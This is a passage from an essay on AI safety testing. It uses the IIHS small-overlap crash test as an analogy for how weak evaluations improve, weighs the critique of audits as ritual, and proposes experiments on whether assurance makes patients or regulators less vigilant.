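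Weak tests can also improve. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that insurers fund, began a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. The institute later found that some manufacturers had strengthened only the driver's side. This was colonisation in Power's sense, and the institute responded by adding a passenger-side test in 2017. Abolishing crash tests because manufacturers had gamed the first version would have left both drivers and passengers less safe.

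The insurers who fund the institute pay when people are injured in crashes, so they save money if it finds faults. Many AI evaluators lack this advantage. AI testing may improve in the same way if its funders also want to find faults.

Testing has also exposed problems that developers had missed. Government testers in Britain and the United States, for example, found safety flaws early enough for developers to fix them before release. It would be unfair to call that testing a ritual, and Power's criticism applies better to checks that nobody expects to change anything, such as an annual audit that has no pass mark and that the regulator barely reads.

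### Whether assurance makes people careless

Critics often argue that weak audits do harm, because people who think someone has checked a system stop checking it themselves. This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence of it for AI safety tests.

The closest evidence is about how people treat an AI's answers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and explanations did not reliably fix this. It also proposes the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. But people may accept a chatbot's fluent answer without ever having heard of a safety test.

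New York's experience doesn't settle the question either. The department missed most of the problems that the comptroller found, but it may have lacked expertise or staff, and nothing suggests that the audits made it less vigilant. The audit reports are also very unlikely to have made applicants careless, since trained students struggled to find them.

Researchers could test the idea directly by giving two randomly chosen groups of patients the same medical chatbot, telling only one group that independent experts had tested it, and planting a few dangerous errors in a simulated consultation. If the patients who heard about the tests caught fewer errors, this would show that the assurance had made them less careful. Researchers could run a similar experiment with regulators by giving them identical technical files, attaching a favourable audit to half the copies, and comparing how many faults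 each group found.
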